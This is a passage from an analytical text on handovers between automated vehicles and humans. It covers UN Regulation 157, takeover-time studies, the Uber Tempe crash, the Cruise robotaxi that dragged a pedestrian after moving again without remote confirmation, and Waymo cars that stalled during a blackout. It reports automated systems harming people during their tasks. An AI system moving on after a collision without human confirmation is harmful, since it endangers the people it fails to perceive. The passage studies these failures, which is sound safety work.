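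Designers can rely on a person's approval for only a limited amount of safety. Leveson and Turner argue that operators cannot verify that software is working correctly unless they have some means of detecting errors. Without that, their approval adds no protection beyond what the machine already has. No operator could have had a good reason to approve an X-ray-strength beam with the turntable set for electrons, so an interlock should have prevented it. An operator could judge better than the machine whether the patient had moved or was in pain, provided she could see him.

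## Automated cars that hand control back to the driver

A car at motorway speed keeps moving while its driver works out what is happening, unlike a radiotherapy machine, which can keep its beam off for as long as the operator needs. The car's speed and its distance from the problem therefore limit how long the driver has to respond.

SAE International's levels of driving automation, which run from 0 to 5, differ in who has to respond when the system reaches its limit. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time and may have to step in without warning. At Level 3, the driver can stop watching but, according to The Star's *UN* (2024), must take over at the system's request. At Level 4, nobody in the car has to respond, and some robotaxis ask remote staff for advice instead. Level 5 cars are fully autonomous.

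When an alert sounds, a Level 2 driver should already know about the lorry ahead, but a Level 3 driver may have been reading for half an hour and would have to notice the lorry and decide what to do about it in the same few seconds.

### The transition demand in UN Regulation No. 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) has the most detailed rules for this kind of handover. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which keep a car in its lane and control its speed without further input from the driver. These systems may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version, in force since January 2021, allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. The 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h the car must be able to change lanes by itself when it has to make a safe stop. The United Nations Treaty Collection's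 *United Nations Regulation No. 157* lists 57 parties to the regulation.

The regulation calls the request to the driver a transition demand. For a planned event, such as reaching the motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before the event if the driver never responds. For an unplanned event, the car must issue it as soon as it detects the event. The regulation's examples of unplanned events are roadworks, bad weather, an approaching emergency vehicle, missing lane markings and a load falling from a truck.

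The regulation defines "unplanned" events narrowly, as those that are unknown in advance but very likely to happen. Manufacturers must declare the types of situation that will trigger a demand. The system must also recognise every situation in which it needs the driver, which is hard when its sensors may have missed the problem. A system failure also triggers a demand, as does the driver unbuckling their seat belt or leaving the seat for more than a second.

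Suppose a car is travelling at 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, when the lane markings disappear. The driver is watching a film on the car's screen and does not respond.

| Time since the demand began | Distance travelled | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0 m | Shows a visual warning, adds a sound or vibration, and stops the film. It keeps driving. |
| 4 seconds at the latest | 144 m | Escalates the warning, which must now include something the driver can feel, such as a brief jerk of the brakes. |
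| 10 seconds at the earliest | 361 m | Turns on its hazard lights and begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, the regulation's name for a controlled stop. |
| About 19 seconds | 524 m | Comes to a standstill. |

The last row assumes that the car holds its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the most that the regulation normally wants in such a stop. The braking distance is

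36.1² / (2 × 4) ≈ 163 metres.

The stop would be longer with gentler braking and shorter if the car slowed down during the ten seconds, as the regulation permits. The car must stop where it reduces the risk most in the circumstances. That may be the hard shoulder if the car can change lanes, but otherwise the car will stop in its own lane.

The ten seconds are a minimum, and the regulation sets no maximum. But after a severe failure, such as a loss of power supply or a brake failure, the car may begin the stop immediately.

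### Emergencies in which the car does not ask

If a load falls onto the road 100 metres ahead of the same car, the car will reach it in 2.8 seconds. To stop in time it has to brake at

36.1² / (2 × 100) ≈ 6.5 metres per second squared.

The regulation treats a collision as imminent if braking at less than 5 metres per second squared cannot avoid it. The car must then brake or swerve by itself, using its full braking power if necessary. It notifies the driver with only a visual signal. Once the danger has passed, the system keeps operating, and the car may drive off again without the driver's approval.

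The driver has less authority than usual during those seconds because the designers decided in advance that a startled person should not always be able to overrule the system. The system may delay switching itself off until the danger is over, and it may weaken or ignore the driver's steering or acceleration if that input is about to cause a collision.

If the car hits something anyway, and traffic law requires drivers to respond to such a collision, the car must respond too, for instance by stopping. It must also issue a transition demand.

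### Switching the system on again

After a minimum risk manoeuvre, the system switches itself off, and the car must not move again without manual input. The driver cannot reactivate the system until they restart the engine. These rules are stricter than those for emergency braking, probably because an unanswered demand to take over suggests a problem with the driver, who may be asleep or ill, as well as with the road.

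As in a robot cell, clearing the stop does not start the automation. The driver has to activate it deliberately, and several other conditions apply:

- The driver is in the seat, belted and available to take over.
- The system has passed its self-check and has no failure that affects safety.
- The data recorder is working.
- The road and the weather are suitable.

If one of these conditions later stops being met, the car normally has to issue a new demand. A driver who takes over in time, for example to steer through roadworks, can hand the driving back to the car once the conditions are met again, without restarting the engine.

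### How long drivers need

Ten seconds is enough for most people to take the wheel, but some need much longer. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for people who had been monitoring the system and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading a newspaper. Individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. A car that allowed only ten seconds would have begun to stop before the slowest drivers took over.

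In *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took over faster in more urgent situations, and more slowly when they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road. In *Take Over!* (2013), Gold and colleagues gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds to deal with an obstacle. The drivers with five seconds decided sooner, but their responses were generally worse.

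Drivers also need time to steady their steering after they take the wheel. Merat and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to Manual*, measured how steadily people kept to their lane after automation switched off in a simulator, and found that they took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise. At 130 km/h, a car covers more than a kilometre in that time. The driver is formally in control throughout, and any bend or roadworks that caused the handover probably lies within that distance.

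All of these drivers knew they were in an experiment, and those in simulators could not be hurt. Someone who has used the system every day for a year without getting an urgent request to take control might well respond more slowly.

### Hands on the wheel

A sensor in the steering wheel can detect touch or force, but not whether the driver has seen the lorry or knows that a motorcycle is in the next lane. Under Regulation No. 157, taking hold of the wheel during a transition demand therefore switches the system off only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive. The car can do so by detecting that the driver is looking mainly at the road ahead or at the mirrors, or that their head movements are directed towards the driving task.

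Watching the road is better evidence of a driver's attention than holding the wheel, but drivers can look at a hazard without understanding that they need to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018), 106 participants supervised a highly reliable automated car on a track for 30 minutes, until the vehicle in front moved aside and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag in the lane. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers still crashed while looking at the object. Telling drivers about the system's limits beforehand did not prevent these crashes. Many drivers had apparently expected the car to handle the object.

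As at Level 2, the participants received no request to act and had to notice the need themselves. With a transition demand, they would have known that the car was not going to handle the situation, and some would probably have braked. An alert can correct a driver's expectation even when it adds nothing to what the driver can see.

A Level 3 car also has to check that the driver is available before it needs them to take over. Under Regulation No. 157, it must detect at least two signs from the past 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls. Without them it must give a warning, and after 15 seconds at most it must issue a transition demand. If a driver fell asleep just after giving both signs, a car that used all the time allowed would take 30 seconds to detect the problem, warn for 15 and then wait at least another 10 before starting to stop. At 130 km/h,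 it would travel about two kilometres with nobody able to take over, so the arrangement is safe only if the system can handle everything on that stretch by itself.

### The new UN rules and the cars on sale

In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems in general, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules are UN Regulation No. 185 and a parallel global technical regulation for countries that belong to a different treaty. An official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected them to enter into force in January 2027.

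The new rules cover cars that need a driver in reserve and cars that do not. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that a car that needs this "fallback user" must verify that the person is ready before transferring control. If nobody is available or responds, the car must bring itself to a safe state. One of the drafting amendments, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), refers to gaze directed at the area relevant to the driving task, so the new regulation also covers more than the driver's hands.

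The larger change is in how manufacturers show that a car is safe. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), they must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* describe less reliance on strict pass-or-fail tests. A manufacturer could use this freedom to give drivers more time to take over on a difficult road. However, a safety case is harder for outsiders to check than a ten-second rule, which they can time with a stopwatch.

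Few drivers have been able to use a Level 3 system. Mercedes-Benz began selling one, Drive Pilot, in Germany in 2022, and BMW followed with Personal Pilot L3 in 2024. Availability varies by country and model year, so a buyer may not be able to order either system in 2026. In Britain, the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, updated in May 2026, is the official record of which vehicles the government has listed as self-driving. Many more cars offer Level 2 assistance, which the United Nations regulates separately under Regulation No. 171.

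### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system. The job of the operator in the driver's seat was to watch the road, keep her hands just above the wheel and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

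The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, partly because Uber had not designed it to handle people crossing away from a crosswalk. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. After each switch it stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she was walking into the car's path. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

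Uber's software then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay for any situation that called for very hard or abrupt braking. During that second, the software could check whether the hazard was real and calculate another path, or the operator could take control. Uber told investigators that it was worried about false alarms, which might make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

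The software did not alert the operator when the one-second delay began. The design made her the main protection in an emergency but relied on her to notice the emergency herself. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision altogether, and by then it could not. Instead, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator started to steer with 0.02 seconds left, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

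The operator had spent most of the last six seconds looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and begin to respond.

Uber could have foreseen that an operator might not be attentive. The NTSB cites research from several industries showing that people are bad at monitoring automation, especially when it rarely fails. Uber had moved from two operators per car to one about five months before the crash, and supervisors seldom checked the videos from the cameras facing the operators.

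### Whether an alert would have helped

An alert at the start of the suppressed second would have come 1.2 seconds before the crash, which was probably too late. Earlier in the trip, the operator took control three seconds after the system warned her that it was disengaging, though that is only one response, in a less urgent situation. She also looked up at about the time an alert would have reached her and still could not prevent the crash.

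Braking would have done more. If the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared for the entire remaining distance, the impact speed would have fallen to roughly 18 mph, though the true figure would have been higher because real brakes take a moment to build up force. The Volvo's own emergency braking might have avoided the crash entirely, but Uber's system disabled it during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, it prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed its sensors worked perfectly, so this is a favourable estimate.

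A useful notice would have had to come earlier, while the software was still changing its classification of the woman. A message such as "Unidentified object ahead" four seconds before impact might have made the operator look up in time. But a car in a city detects many objects that it cannot classify, and an operator who heard that message for each one would soon stop listening. Slowing down while the classification was uncertain would have allowed more time without taking up the operator's attention.

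After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard even when it could only reduce the force of a collision. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph, so this does not show that its original concern was unfounded.

### When asking the driver adds to the danger

Handing over to a person sounds like the cautious choice, because a human then makes the decision. It is cautious only if the driver has enough time:

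time until harm > time to notice + time to understand + time to act.

In Tempe, 1.2 seconds remained before impact when the software recognised the emergency. With the fallen load, 2.8 seconds remained. Holding off braking in either case so that a person could decide would make a crash more likely and leave that person looking responsible for a situation they had no time to change.

There are still good reasons to ask the driver to take over. A driver may see a way past an obstacle that the software would treat as a blocked road, and a car that stops in a motorway lane endangers everyone behind it. Asking also does little harm if the car keeps driving, and braking when necessary, as though nobody will answer. Regulation No. 157 requires this for as long as the demand lasts, and that requirement protects people more than the request does.

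A severe failure, such as a loss of power or brakes, can take that protection away. The car may no longer be able to meet the regulation's requirements, in which case it only has to aim for a safe transition back to the driver. A driver who was reading a moment ago may have to take over a damaged car with almost no time to prepare. A takeover request cannot make up for that lack of time, so the manufacturer has to provide enough backup steering and braking for the car to stop without the driver's help.

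## The Cruise robotaxi that moved again after hitting a pedestrian

An empty robotaxi has no driver to take over, so after a crash its software has to decide whether to stay put or move out of the road. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a woman and stopped with her underneath it. A twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

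The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise had told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined why the car had moved. Quinn Emanuel interviewed no regulators, and Cruise redacted much of Exponent's technical detail.

### From the first impact to the final stop

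The woman was crossing 5th Street at Market Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed in front of the robotaxi and stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan with a human driver hit her there at 21.7 mph without braking, carried her for 1.7 seconds and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. The Nissan's driver fled. Exponent reconstructed the sequence from the robotaxi's data:

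| Time from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 seconds | The Nissan hits the woman. The robotaxi is in the next lane at 17.6 mph. |
| −0.78 seconds | She lands in the robotaxi's lane. The car is about 21.5 feet from where it will hit her. |
| −0.25 seconds | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer right. |
| 0 seconds | It hits her at 18.6 mph. |
| 0.23 seconds | Its left front wheel runs over her. |
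| 1.78 seconds | It stops. |
| 1.83 seconds | It starts to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph. |
| 5.8 seconds | A wheel diagnostic triggers another stop. |
| 8.8 seconds | It comes to rest. |

The robotaxi could have narrowly avoided her by braking the instant she landed in its lane. Exponent thought a human driver probably could not have. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, is more critical of how the car approached the crossing. While the woman was in its lane, it sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted she would leave the lane in time. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), he points out that California requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

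The car stopped dragging the woman partly by luck. According to a passage of the Quinn Emanuel report quoted by The Autopian, its left rear wheel was spinning on top of her leg, at a different speed from the other wheels. The software wrongly diagnosed a failed wheel-speed sensor and stopped the car. Without that diagnosis, the car might have kept driving for up to 100 feet to find a place to stop.

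### Why the car pulled over

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car's software chose how to respond to a collision based on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay put.

Pulling over is usually sensible, because staying in the lane after, say, scraping a parked van risks a second crash. San Francisco's emergency services had complained dozens of times about robotaxis blocking roads and getting in the way at emergencies. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have influenced the rule, but the published investigation gives no reason for it other than reaching a minimal risk condition.

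The rule depended on how the software classified the crash. The collision system inferred the point of impact from the woman's last tracked position. By then she was so close to the car that its bodywork hid most of her from the lidar sensors, which measure distance with lasers. They could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The system therefore recorded a side impact, which required a stop in the outermost lane, instead of a frontal impact, which required an emergency stop.

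The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but it moved anyway because the edge of that lane was wrong on its map. Exponent calls the side-impact error the root cause and the map error a contributing factor, but a correct map alone might have kept the car still.

Better recognition of pedestrians would not necessarily have kept the car from moving again. When selecting a response to a collision, the software treated anything that was not a motor vehicle as a person. It had already allowed for the possibility that the car might have hit someone, but it still moved the car because it had the person's location wrong.

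The software had made several other mistakes in the few seconds before that choice. It predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision, but did not plan for one. It then tracked her only intermittently and finally lost track of her. After the impact, it used the same faulty tracking to decide whether it was safe to keep driving.

A collision is evidence that a robot's picture of events may be wrong, since the robot presumably did not plan to hit anyone. Its record in ordinary driving is also a poor guide to how well it can locate a person lying against its bumper. The Cruise car had evidence that its picture was wrong, because the woman's feet and lower legs were visible to its left side camera from the impact until the final stop, but the software never identified them. In Exponent's view, an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something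 and would not have driven on without investigating. A robotaxi needs somebody else to look under the car, which a human driver could get out and do.

### What the remote staff saw

Cruise's remote assistance contractors in Arizona did not watch its cars continuously, and became involved only when a car contacted them. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) notes that the robotaxi sent them a request for guidance after the crash. It then moved without waiting for a reply, so in practice the request was only a notification.

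Seconds after the impact, the car sent a three-second clip with sound. According to Koopman's reconstruction, staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, after the dragging had begun, and apparently saw a slightly delayed feed. A Cruise employee interviewed some of them the following week. According to the interview notes, one had seen the pedestrian "flung onto hood of AV" and could "see and hear the bumps", and another had seen that the car "was already pulling over to the side".

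These notes are the main evidence of what the staff saw, and they are limited. Quinn Emanuel learned of the two workers late; one declined an interview and the other did not reply. Cruise's chief operating officer told colleagues the next morning that the car had moved one or two car lengths before the remote connection. Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation could not establish exactly what the team saw that evening.

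A bystander called 911 about two minutes after the crash. Nobody at Cruise is known to have called the emergency services. When the emergency crew arrived, they repeatedly told the remote staff over the car's voice link to keep the vehicle still.

### Would waiting have prevented the dragging?

Koopman argues that the dragging would not have happened if the car had waited for remote confirmation before moving. He considers it unwise to let a robotaxi move after an injury crash without a human driver's input or a very fast response from a remote operator while the technology is still immature. He also wants the position of every vulnerable person, including anyone who might be under the car, to be unambiguous before the car moves.

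Such a rule needs a trigger that works even when the software misclassifies the crash. A rule limited to frontal impacts would have failed here, because the software recorded a side impact. A rule covering any collision with something other than a motor vehicle would have kept the car stopped. That rule would also stop the car after it hit a traffic cone, but in most of those cases a remote worker could quickly clear it to continue.

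The connection was probably fast enough. If staff connected about five seconds after the impact, the car would have had to stay stopped for only about three seconds before someone could see its camera feeds. The worker would then have needed more time to understand the scene, especially if many cars needed help at once. These delays would not have mattered to the woman as long as the car stayed stopped by default until it received a reply. With that default, a lost connection would delay traffic without causing the car to move.

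It is less certain that a remote worker would have given the right answer. The car had no camera underneath, but its side camera showed the pedestrian's legs. A worker who saw her land on the bonnet and disappear would also have had good reason to suspect that she was under the car. At a meeting the next day, Cruise told a federal regulator that its remote staff could detect a trapped pedestrian.

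But people can miss things on video. A Cruise vice president showed the full recording to the mayor's office over a poor connection and did not notice the dragging. Two employees who watched it on a good connection later that day noticed at once that the car had moved again. Twenty minutes after the crash, Cruise's incident team still classed it as a minor collision, even though remote staff had apparently seen the woman on the bonnet.

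The wording of the request would also have mattered. If the car had reported a minor side impact and asked to pull over, a busy worker might well have said yes. The Therac-25 operator similarly approved another dose based on a wrong reading. A more useful request would have been "I hit something that may be a person and have lost track of it. Can you see anyone near or under the car?" The worker would also have needed the footage from before the impact, since the current view might have shown only an empty street.

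The strongest objection is that a stationary car is a hazard too. Suppose that a person ends up under the car in one of every 500 collisions covered by the rule, and that each check takes 30 seconds. The cost of preventing one dragging would be

500 × 30 seconds = 15,000 seconds,

or a little over four hours of blocked lane, spread across 500 crashes. That seems a reasonable price on a city street with a 25 mph limit, where the car can put on its hazard lights. It might not be on a motorway, where traffic approaches much faster. On 5th Street the robotaxi had almost nothing to gain by moving, because it was already in the outermost lane.

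Koopman also argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early. A safety driver could have stopped the car without waiting for a connection and then called for help. The Uber crash in Tempe shows that a driver may not be watching the road, but even a distracted one would probably have noticed the car running over somebody.

### The recall

On 2 November 2023, Cruise filed a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The recall covered the collision-detection software in all 950 of Cruise's driverless systems. Cruise said the updated software would have kept the car still on 2 October. The company updated its supervised test cars first and promised to update the driverless fleet before returning it to the road. The recall report does not mention waiting for remote confirmation, so the remedy seems to have been a better automatic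 decision rather than a requirement to ask permission.

The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, called the crash an extremely rare "edge case", and he and the chief operating officer kept the cars running. Cruise estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of its 950 cars drove 100 miles a day, the fleet could have one such collision as often as every 105 days or as rarely as about every three years.

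NHTSA had also opened a wider investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, including five collisions, three of which caused injuries. The agency closed the investigation in January 2025 because the recall addressed the defect and Cruise had ceased operations.

### The Waymo collision in Santa Monica

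On 23 January 2026, a robotaxi from Waymo, a Cruise competitor, hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account, says she ran into the road between two stopped vehicles. The robotaxi had been travelling at 17 mph and braked before it hit her. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

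The robotaxi stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote assistance worker in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police. The car cleared the lane only after a person had been able to look at the scene.

This case was much easier because it was daylight, the street was dry, and the girl had walked away from the car, so the worker did not have to work out whether she was underneath. The NTSB does not say how long the car blocked the lane, or whether its software would have kept it there if nobody had answered. The collision shows that a remote worker can call for help and then move the car, but not how reliably this would work if a person were trapped out of sight.

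### A video in place of an explanation

Cruise's duty to explain began that night. At 3:45 a.m. an engineering director posted in an internal chat channel that the car had driven on after stopping and that the woman had probably been under it. More than 100 employees attended a 6:00 a.m. meeting where the dragging came up. Cruise then spent the day briefing officials.

Cruise planned to play a 45-second video from nine cameras, let the "video speak for itself" and answer questions. Before the call with NHTSA, a company lawyer described the car's second movement as the "biggest issue candidly", and the team prepared an answer about it. During the call the video kept freezing or going blank, and NHTSA never saw it clearly to the end. Two of the regulators still thanked Cruise and said that the video was worth a thousand words. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Someone on the call said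 that a car should never drive off while a person is trapped beneath it, though participants disagree about who said it first. Nobody pointed out that the Cruise car had done this.

Later that day, Cruise showed the video over a working connection to San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials, who had no power over the company's permits. They asked to see it again, and when one asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, Cruise said yes.

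Even if the video had been shown perfectly, it would not have fully explained what happened. It could show that the car moved, but not that its software had recorded a side impact or that its map was wrong. Only one of the nine camera views showed the dragging. Accident investigators, for whom the draft standard IEEE P7001 defines separate levels of transparency, would also have needed the software's log.

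Cruise also left the dragging out of its first report to NHTSA, on 3 October, although federal rules required a description of events before, during and after the crash. It stated in its ten-day report that there were no updates, and mentioned the second movement in its 30-day report, after GM urged it to. Its press team told reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the woman, and kept saying so for hours after senior members of the team knew that this was untrue.

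Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and a fixation on correcting news stories that had left out the Nissan. It found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. Smith (2024) notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. Koopman advises readers to assume that both investigations present Cruise as favourably as possible.

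### The consequences for Cruise

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, effective immediately. It said the video it saw on 3 October ended at the car's first stop, and Cruise had not disclosed any further movement. Most of the Cruise employees present remembered playing the full video, but a forensic check of the presenter's computer could not confirm or rule this out. Quinn Emanuel thought the dispute did not matter, because it was undisputed that Cruise had not told the DMV about the dragging.

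Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide two days later. Welch (2024) reported in *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* that Vogt resigned within weeks and that the company fired nine executives and cut almost a quarter of its workforce. In a blog post, Cruise accepted Quinn Emanuel's conclusions and disclosed that the US Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission were looking into the matter. The woman survived her severe injuries and, according to press reports that Koopman cites, will receive a settlement of $8 million to $12 million.

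The official penalties were much smaller. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, had ordered Cruise to show why it should not be punished for withholding information. Cruise offered to pay $75,000, and the commission approved a penalty of $112,500 in June 2024. That September, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports.

The criminal case was also about a written report. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in a deferred prosecution agreement with the Department of Justice that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. NHTSA had received the full video at 1:40 p.m. on the day after the crash, 57 minutes before Cruise filed its first written report, which left out the dragging.

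## Waymo robotaxis that asked a person and waited

After the Cruise crash, Koopman proposed that a robotaxi should wait for a remote worker before moving again. This works only if someone answers quickly enough and correctly. Waymo's cars already send questions to remote workers, and for some questions the car stays where it is until it gets a reply. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, replies came so slowly that waiting cars added to the traffic jams. About three weeks later, in Austin, Texas, a worker gave a wrong answer about a school bus picking up children, and the car drove past it.

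### How a Waymo car asks for help

Waymo's cars ask a remote worker for help when they meet something ambiguous. In an example from Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), a car reaches a construction site where the traffic cones stand in an unusual pattern and asks which lane they close off. The worker can watch live video from the car's outside cameras and look at a 3D picture of what the car has detected. The worker can also rewind the recording to see what happened a moment earlier, which would have been useful after the Cruise crash.

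A worker's help can range from answering a question or marking a lane as closed to telling the car to use a particular lane or proposing a path for it. The car can reject any of this advice. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating remote assistance, Waymo described a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter that path.

Whether a Waymo car waits for an answer depends on the question. Waymo told Markey that its cars sometimes ask even when they could confidently proceed, and that they settle the vast majority of their questions themselves before a worker answers. These questions cause almost no delay, because the car moves on as soon as it has worked out what to do. But at a traffic signal that has lost power, a car that asks for confirmation waits until a worker replies. Only questions that make the car wait are permission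 requests, and a slow reply to one leaves the car stopped in the road.

After a collision, a Waymo car alerts a worker to confirm what happened, but Waymo designed it to pull over with or without that confirmation. The Cruise car dragged a woman while pulling over, so this design is safe only if the car can tell that nobody is underneath it. Waymo's cars evidently do not always pull over at once, since the one in Santa Monica first stopped in its lane.

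Waymo also has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in the outside lane of a fast road, a specially trained worker can move it onto the shoulder at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

### About 70 workers for 3,000 cars

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one worker for every 43 cars, although not every car is on the road at once. About half of the workers are in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest are in two cities in the Philippines. The 70 include a US team that deals with collisions, police and towing.

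The fleet was providing about 400,000 rides a week, which is roughly 2,400 an hour, or 34 for each worker on duty. A worker who never took a break could give each ride less than two minutes of attention on average, so the arrangement depends on most rides needing no help or only a few seconds of it. Each worker takes a request from whichever car needs help, answers it and returns to the pool, rather than following a particular car.

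A worker first sees the scene when the question arrives and has to understand it quickly. Waymo measures workers on correctness and handling time, which can conflict because rewinding the video makes an answer more reliable but slower. Someone who has given the same harmless answer all morning may also start approving by habit, as the Therac-25's operators did. Waymo checks a sample of answers and takes workers off live requests after a mistake until they have retrained.

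The workers' distance from the cars probably matters less. A signal typically takes 150 milliseconds one way between a car and a US centre, and 250 milliseconds for a centre abroad. A person needs seconds to look at a scene and decide, so the extra tenth of a second makes little difference to a stopped car.

Waymo refused to tell Senator Markey how often its cars ask for help, calling the figure a trade secret. He had written to seven companies, and School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* says that none disclosed how often their workers intervene. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that he then asked NHTSA to investigate. In its report, Markey's office argues that a car with nobody behind the wheel needs much stricter safeguards for remote assistance than one with a human backup.

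In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers, whatever companies call them. He thinks the issue is whether the car and the remote worker together are acceptably safe. Outsiders cannot judge that without knowing how many questions the workers get, or how many more they could handle in an emergency.

### The San Francisco blackout

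On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but a car sometimes asked a worker to confirm that it was safe to cross. Three days later, Waymo explained in a blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that it had introduced these confirmations out of caution when its driverless service was new. They had worked well enough in smaller outages.

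Waymo (2026) gave a timeline of the day in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. The first traffic signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of confirmation requests rose far above normal, and workers took longer to reply. Some cars stood at junctions where the signals were out until a worker answered. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended rides and began parking its cars or calling them back to their depots.

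Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area, and the fleet recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of about two per car. After over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, people had to retrieve it by hand.

Some of the 1,593 stops happened away from dark signals. The commission counts any stop of at least 120 seconds in which a car cannot proceed without outside help, but Waymo argues that someone would have to review each stop by hand to be certain that the car needed help. Some cars may have been in a traffic jam. Waymo's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, evidently most of them without a long stop.

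The 96% figure describes how the stops ended but not how long they lasted. A car that blocked a junction for two minutes and one that blocked it for forty would both count as having driven on. The commission had asked about the length of the stops, but Waymo gave no durations in its answer.

City officials described the consequences at a hearing on 2 March 2026. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Officials also complained that Waymo responded slowly to the city's emergency staff, taking almost an hour in one case. Waymo apologised, but declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

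The two accounts agree more closely than they first appear to. The city counted at least 63 manual retrievals, and Waymo's figure, slightly less than 4% of 1,593 stops, also comes to about 63. The transportation authority wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it must have been counting stops, because only 829 cars were in the area. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, and the city reported at least two.

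The 1,593 stops obstructed three emergency responses, or about one per 500 stops. This average hides most of the harm, because a short stop in front of an ambulance may lead to a death, while a long stop on a quiet street does very little harm. A waiting car usually cannot predict which kind of stop it is making.

### How a backlog grows

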